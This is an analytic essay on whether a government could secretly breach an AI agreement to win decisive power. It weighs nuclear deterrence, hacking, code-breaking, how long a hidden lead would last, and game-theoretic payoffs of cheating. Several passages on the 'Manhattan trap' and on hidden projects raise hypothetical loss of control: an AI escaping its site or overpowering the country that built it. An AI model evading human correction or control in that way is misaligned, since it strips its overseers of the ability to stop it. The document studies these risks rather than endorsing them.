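*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief that a lead in AI can become decisive power the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI takes over AI research, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader uses its AI to design new weapons and operate them on a huge scale. It then disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes so that nobody can challenge it again. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which many researchers doubt.

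Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology, including guided weapons, stealth aircraft and tank sights, was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Lawfare noted that he was raising an investment fund based on this thesis, so he also had money at stake.

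Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write Plan A, made a similar conversion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that several great powers since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten every army of 1910 combined. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years. He put the chance that some project would get far enough ahead at 30 percent or more, even if AI improved gradually.

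By the same conversion, a government with few hidden chips might work for ten years and gain less than a year's worth of AI progress.

Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had built much else. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI-generated deceptions would leave a rival unsure what was happening. They point out that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so nobody can list all the threats in advance.

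The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War shows at most that a country without them can be dominated, and the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training with them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country facing superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the Spanish. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, had already debated that comparison, and some pointed out that the Spanish had help from epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. That is plausible, but recruiting them would be hard to keep secret.

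### From a design to an army

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, most contributors doubt that a lead in AI would turn into military power so quickly. James Fearon argues that if an AI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, for example, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of production details, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Karl Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years to absorb advanced AI after it arrives.

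Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compares armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. He was one of the national security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security*, a study by OpenAI staff (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a weapon takes two years to design and eight years to build, test and put into service. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 8.2. Even instant design would save only two years. To gain much more, the government would have to speed up production and training as well. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do this, but a boom in robot factories would be harder to hide than a data centre.

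Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that American AI chips could produce several times as much text in a day as people have ever written in books, yet this had not changed the foundations of national power. They thought that either AI was not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use it, just as factory owners at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

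The delay may be shorter for a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Organisations built around AI can change quickly. Anthropic's AI, for example, writes over 90 percent of the company's code.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the strongest reply to Fearon on this point, in the same volume. They expect AI to make civilian machines much easier to turn into weapons. A country with a large fleet of farm or delivery drones could retrain their software for battlefield reconnaissance in hours. It could also fit missile launchers to crewless cargo ships that look like any others. A violator could therefore build part of its army openly, under cover of ordinary business. Arming the machines and practising with them would still take longer than retraining software, and somebody might notice.

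The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, which did not lead to American domination of the world. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog series on how AI might bring world domination, recounts that some senior American officers favoured a preventive war in the early Cold War. President Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people it would kill. It is also unclear whether the United States could have won such a war while it had few bombs. A commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

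### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons made strength less decisive in conflicts between great powers. Before they existed, the stronger side usually won. He thinks a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, but it has not been able to make North Korea stop building them. So even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

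To escape this, the leader would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon. Aschenbrenner supports his hopes for missile defence with an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. That is an excellent result against ordinary warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, about three would have got through. If a defence stops each of N warheads with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it stops them all is

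pᴺ = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all 300, the defence would need about a 99.98 percent chance of intercepting each one. Even then, Fearon suggests, instead of using missiles the rival could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or release underwater drones near the leader's ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

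A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. If this took 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be only 37 percent. But if the attacker had backups that allowed two independent attempts at each step, the chance would rise to 99.9 percent. So a long list of small risks would not necessarily protect the victim.

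Backups don't help if one mistake ruins many steps at once. For example, decoys might fool every sensor, or the rival might have a submarine that the attacker doesn't know about. The attacker can't rehearse the strike against the real forces, so it has no good way to measure this risk. Fearon also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, however advanced.

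Pruet and colleagues are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The United States is planning twelve new missile submarines that are meant to serve for decades after that. AI might, for example, discover materials for much better magnetic detectors, although it had not done so when the study came out in February 2026. The detectors would still have to cover a lot of ocean. Fearon also reports a suggestion that countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal and Superior.

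Secrecy weakens part of Fearon's argument. He expects rivals to respond to new threats with decoys, new hiding places and other ways of delivering bombs, but they can respond only to threats they suspect. If a government secretly learned to track submarines, its rival might keep relying on submarines that were no longer safe. But a secret weapon is even harder to test than a known one, and rivals can spread their forces out as a precaution.

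The size of the rival's arsenal matters too. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each North Korean warhead, so at least one of 60 was almost certain to survive. If AI raised that chance to 99 percent, the probability that at least one survived would fall to 45 percent. A rival with 600 warheads would still have a 99.8 percent chance of keeping at least one, and would keep six on average. Fearon's conclusion is therefore convincing for large nuclear powers with varied forces, but less so for a country with a few dozen warheads.

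### Uses that need little hardware

Code-breaking, hacking and persuasion are the natural first uses for a hidden project because they can begin as soon as the model is ready, without a new factory or army. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of a few months depends heavily on them.

AI could help with code-breaking by finding new mathematics. Pruet and colleagues worry that it might threaten even the new codes meant to withstand quantum computers, because AI is getting better at mathematics and designing algorithms.

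Suddenly discovering a way to break encryption would do the most damage, because organisations are slow to change the encryption they use. The mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for breaking encryption in 1994, and the US standards agency announced a competition to find replacement encryption methods in 2015. Even if good replacements had been ready, organisations would have needed many years to adopt them.

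A government that found a way to break its rivals' codes could keep it secret and read their messages, including old ones it had stored. Pruet and colleagues note that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, the basis of much modern encryption, and kept it secret for years before outsiders described it.

Code-breaking would give the government very good intelligence, but nothing close to domination. Fearon suggests protecting nuclear orders with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. If the sender uses each random key only once, better mathematics does not help an eavesdropper.

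Hacking could do more direct damage. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They count it as a means to subnuclear dominance, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues point out that AI may become extraordinarily good at a few things before it is good at everything, and cite its rapid improvement in cybersecurity as an example. A secret project might therefore have an AI capable of dangerous hacking long before it had a superintelligence.

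Fearon expects nuclear forces to be much harder to disable. Their operators already keep many control systems off outside networks and could isolate them more strictly. A cyberattack would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike. He concedes that conventional forces are more exposed. If one side could find every intruder in its own systems and disable the enemy's communications, its army would have a great advantage for a while. This is the most plausible way a hidden model could give one side military dominance below the nuclear level.

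Persuasion is a less promising route to power. Fearon observes that online propaganda has so far mostly split democratic publics into groups with conflicting views of reality and made them doubt that anyone can be trusted. A government could use AI to worsen this division and distrust in a rival country, making it harder for people there to act together, but the rival would still be able to fire its missiles.

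A much more capable model might do better. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or persuade huge majorities of anything, but he considers this fanciful and expects more of the same distrust and division.

### Secrecy against use

Earlier violators found that a weapon cannot frighten rivals who don't know about it, and the problem is worse for some uses of AI. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after rivals learn of them, from covert ones, which don't. A nuclear missile is a public capability, so its owner can get concessions by threatening to fire it. If the owner of a covert capability, such as a hidden way into a rival's computers, threatens to use it, the rival will start looking for it, so the owner has to either use it or keep it secret.

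Suppose a government announces it can switch off its rival's air defences. Without proof, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it proves the claim by switching off one radar, the rival's engineers will learn something about how the government got in. A large drone army would be a more convincing threat, but the government would have had to build it without anyone noticing.

The rival might also overestimate the violator's AI capabilities. Sarah Kreps points out that nobody can count these capabilities as they count missiles, and she considers this uncertainty more dangerous than advanced AI itself. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. A violator that hinted at secret capabilities could win a concession, as Hitler benefited when France and Britain overestimated his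 forces in 1936. It could also provoke an attack before it was ready.

The government could use the AI in some ways without revealing it, such as reading messages, getting better advice in negotiations and speeding up its laboratories. Pruet and colleagues describe an AI that plans further ahead than the enemy's and can set traps, such as a tempting change in supply routes that turns out badly only many moves later. They also warn that outsiders may be unable to see scientific discoveries that AI makes inside a small data centre. These gains could build up for years, but the government would have to hold back, because if it foiled every plan its rival made, the rival would suspect a spy or a broken code.

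Waiting is also risky, because rivals may catch up or discover the project. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that a government sure of success would therefore take the first workable opportunity. But its weapons would be least tested then, so Fearon's doubts about untested first strikes would apply most strongly.

### How long would the lead last?

Rivals are close behind the best public AI models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They think any power in the lead would be too unsure how far ahead it was, and for how long, to try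 anything dramatic.

But they also assume that AI development will stay mostly commercial and visible. A secret project would be neither, which would make it much harder to copy. When a company releases a model, its rivals can see what is possible, query the model and train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside a secret project could query its model, so a secret lead would probably last longer than the three-month gap.

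Kokotajlo explains how a project could stay ahead without being the most productive, by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret. Suppose an agreement makes ten companies publish all their work. Each company makes ten discoveries a year, and a secret project makes one a year. After three years, each company knows of 300 discoveries and the project knows of 303. The project is ahead of every company although it made only about 1 percent of the discoveries. But three extra discoveries may be worth very little, especially to a project with few chips.

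Spies could end such a lead, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would end it quickly, because AI may speed up research much more than it speeds up spying. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. This is a weak comparison for AI, because the Soviets still had to build reactors and factories after stealing the bomb designs, while someone who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

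Brundage thinks American companies are far from able to keep out sophisticated government hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind, limited mainly by their computing power. A model would be safer at a small government site with no outside connections than at a company, but it would lose some of that protection if the government moved it to large data centres, where many more people and machines would handle it.

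If rivals discovered the project, they could restart their own research with far more chips. Let g be the violator's lead, in years of progress at the rivals' full speed, and let v be its pace as a share of theirs. If its lead does not compound, they catch up in

g ÷ (1 − v)

years. In the earlier estimates, a project working at 7 percent of its rivals' pace for ten years while they stood still would gain a lead of 0.7 years. They would close it in about nine months. At 16 percent, the lead would be 1.6 years and they would need almost two years. If the violator answered by moving its work to all its declared chips, its pace might rise to about 42 percent of theirs, as in the Chinese example. The leads would then last about 14 months and 33 months.

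Rivals would also need some time to get up to full speed. Even so, if Mueller is right about how slowly armed forces absorb AI, these leads are probably too short for the violator to build a new kind of army. They are long enough for hacking and code-breaking, so the violator would have to win with those or frighten its rivals into giving in before they caught up.

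## Would a government take the gamble?

A government that builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains no power over its rivals and may lose everything it already has. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. Governments that secretly built missiles and radars never faced this risk, but one considering breaking an AI agreement has to weigh it against the power it might gain.

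### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises used to justify a race for such AI, but argue that racing would defeat its own purpose.

The racers believe that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that this requires a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains, and that the leap must overcome nuclear deterrence. They also assume that governments understand all this and care most about their own survival.

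On those premises, a race makes war more likely. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might try a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike and hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons.

Losing control would also be disastrous, because an AI that could defeat every army could defeat the country that built it. A sudden leap would leave developers little time to adapt safety methods that had worked on weaker systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that the chance of losing control must be higher if the racers are right about the leap, though they do not estimate that chance.

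The few people in charge of the AI could also overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would endanger the democracy it was meant to protect. A dictator would not mind a threat to democracy, but would have good reason to fear the officials running the project.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is about an open race. Secrecy removes part of the danger, because rivals cannot attack a project they don't know about. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a large enough project, and the estimates of hidden compute mostly support them. A project small enough to hide would probably be too slow for a sudden leap. The risk of war would then be greatest when the violator moved its work to its declared data centres.

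Their argument about loss of control is less complete. The racers' premises imply that losing control would be terrible, but they don't establish how likely it is. Officials can believe, without contradiction, that superintelligence would be decisive and that their own engineers could control it.

### How much danger would deter a cheater?

The payoffs in Gan's model give a rough answer. If p is the chance of catastrophe, a breakout that rivals fail to stop is worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8, and compliance is worth 2.5. Cheating stops paying when

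5(1 − p) − 0.8 < 2.5, or p > 34 percent

Gan's own figure for p is 20 percent. The table shows how greater danger makes the inspectors' job easier, assuming a cheater they catch in time still ends up with 1.0.

| Chance of catastrophe in a breakout | Value of a successful breakout | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.7 | 44 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.2 | 32 percent |
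| 30 percent | 2.7 | 12 percent |
| 34 percent | 2.5 | None |

A government that valued strategic control more would accept more risk. If control were worth 20 times as much as survival, instead of four times, the break-even risk would rise to 50 percent. It could never pass 55 percent, because a government that complies already has half the control and a 90 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it.

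Gan also treats a catastrophe as the loss of everything a country values, and nothing worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, allows it to be much worse than that. If winning is better than a world without superintelligence by an amount W, and catastrophe is worse than that world by D, the break-even chance is

W/(W + D)

This is 50 percent if D equals W, 10 percent if D is nine times W and 1 percent if D is 99 times W. The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that only a chance of catastrophe well above 50 percent would stop countries from cheating.

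Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of Gan's 34 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a comparable disaster. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. With Gan's values, a government would comply if it shared Kokotajlo's view, but would cheat if it believed the median forecast and expected to get away with it.

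### Leaders who see less danger

A government would act on its own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides what happens to everyone. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 40 percent and five governments could cheat. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly estimating the danger at below 34 percent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

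Leaders might also see the danger and go ahead anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. During the Cold War, some people similarly said they would rather be dead than live under communism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce AI agreements, also raises the possibility of a gamble for decisive advantage.

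The country that is behind has more reason to gamble. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two countries each choose whether to race or to pause for safety. If a country that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. Their formulas then imply that the leader will pause, whatever its rival does, if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower will join the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad. If both think catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races.

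Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would make a joint pause more likely. They rely mostly on expert statements, American polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what a leader would do with a chance to break an agreement secretly.

### Smaller violations

A government that is afraid of superintelligence could still cheat a little. It might train models slightly above the permitted limit, or collect forbidden algorithms without using them. Suppose that, in Gan's terms, a small violation raises a country's share of control from 50 to 60 percent, costs 0.3 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 12 percent. It is worth

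0.88 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.3 ≈ 2.7

That beats compliance, which is worth 2.5. A full breakout with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe would be worth only 2.2. Governments that were very frightened of AI would probably also agree on a lower limit, so exceeding it slightly would be safer.

A violation that stayed this small would bring a limited advantage, much like Russia's cruise missile. But it might grow, because each successful step would make the next one look safe. If every step carried a separate 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total after 20 steps would be 33 percent, almost at Gan's break-even point. A government could gradually take a gamble that it would have refused if it had been proposed all at once.

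### Is a hidden project more dangerous?

Secrecy would probably make the work less safe. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy makes loss of control and concentration of power more likely. Publishing training methods, as Kokotajlo proposes, would speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. Nobody outside a secret project could point out its mistakes. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security may deter the best researchers, and the leaders of a project with few chips would be reluctant to use them for safety tests.

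In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so a year of safety research cuts the danger from an AI of given ability by about 64 percent in the leading country but only 40 percent in the follower. After three years, the follower's AI would be almost five times as dangerous as an equally capable one in the leading country. Nobody has measured the real difference, and a secret project might do better or worse than the model's follower.

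A hidden project would have some safety advantages. Its researchers could read published safety research, and slow progress would give them time to apply it. An isolated site with a few thousand chips would also give an AI fewer ways to escape. But the violator would lose most of these protections if it moved the model to its declared data centres for a final dash. The project would probably be most dangerous then, because the violator would be in a hurry and using far more chips than before to run a system that no outsider had ever tested.

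### What earlier violators risked

The Soviet Union accepted serious risks to its own people. In the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, most victims lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Because the authorities blamed tainted meat, they could not openly warn people that they might have breathed in spores. The germ weapons programme continued for years afterwards.

The accidental anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk ended without reaching the leaders in Moscow, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. An accident in the programme's smallpox work could have been much worse. Leaders who would risk an outbreak in a distant city might refuse to gamble on AI, but only if they believed it threatened their own lives and power. Sverdlovsk is also a reason to doubt that a minor AI accident would stop a secret project, since admitting the accident could expose the violation.

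Scientists in the Manhattan Project were more careful with a danger to everyone. Some feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated the chance before the first test and found it was small. Katzke and Futerman write that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so a leader can more easily believe whatever estimate is convenient.

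### Cheating out of fear

A government may cheat out of fear, even if it doesn't want the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a passage in which Aschenbrenner expects AI treaties to be unstable, partly because each side will fear that the other is about to break out.

Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. The government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds, though it would prefer that nobody did. The example leaves out war. If building also carried a separate 12 percent chance of a disastrous war, the total risk would be about 21 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.88), and holding back would be slightly safer.

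They call this situation a trust dilemma, because each country wants to comply if the other complies and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when each applies. Let A be the value of finishing first, B the value of finishing second and c the cost to both countries of the danger that racing creates. If x is a cautious country's chance of beating one that races, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma when

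(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than that, the game is a trust dilemma. In either case, a country that expects its rival to race will want to race too. This is partly because the danger in the model is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that joins late adds nothing to it. If two reckless projects are in fact more dangerous than one, the model overstates the temptation to race.

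How much trust a country needs depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman give each country 10 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that complies alone gets 0. If s is the chance that the rival complies, complying is better when

10s > 2s + (1 − s), or s > 11 percent

They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But they chose these numbers only to illustrate a trust dilemma, and Gan's values are less encouraging. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whether one country builds or both do, a breakout is worth 2.2 and no longer tempts a country that trusts its rival. A country that complies while its rival breaks out gets 0.4, compared with 1.0 if it races too. Without inspections, it would then need to be at least 67 percent sure that its rival was complying for compliance to be the better choice.

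This kind of fear can reinforce itself. A government might start a small secret project as insurance, and a rival that found traces of it would have reason to start one too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was still secretly making germ weapons, although it had given them up.

Inspections can reassure a frightened government by showing that its rival is complying. They offer much less to a government that wants the prize and trusts its own engineers. Such a government will comply only if it expects its rivals to catch it and stop it in time.
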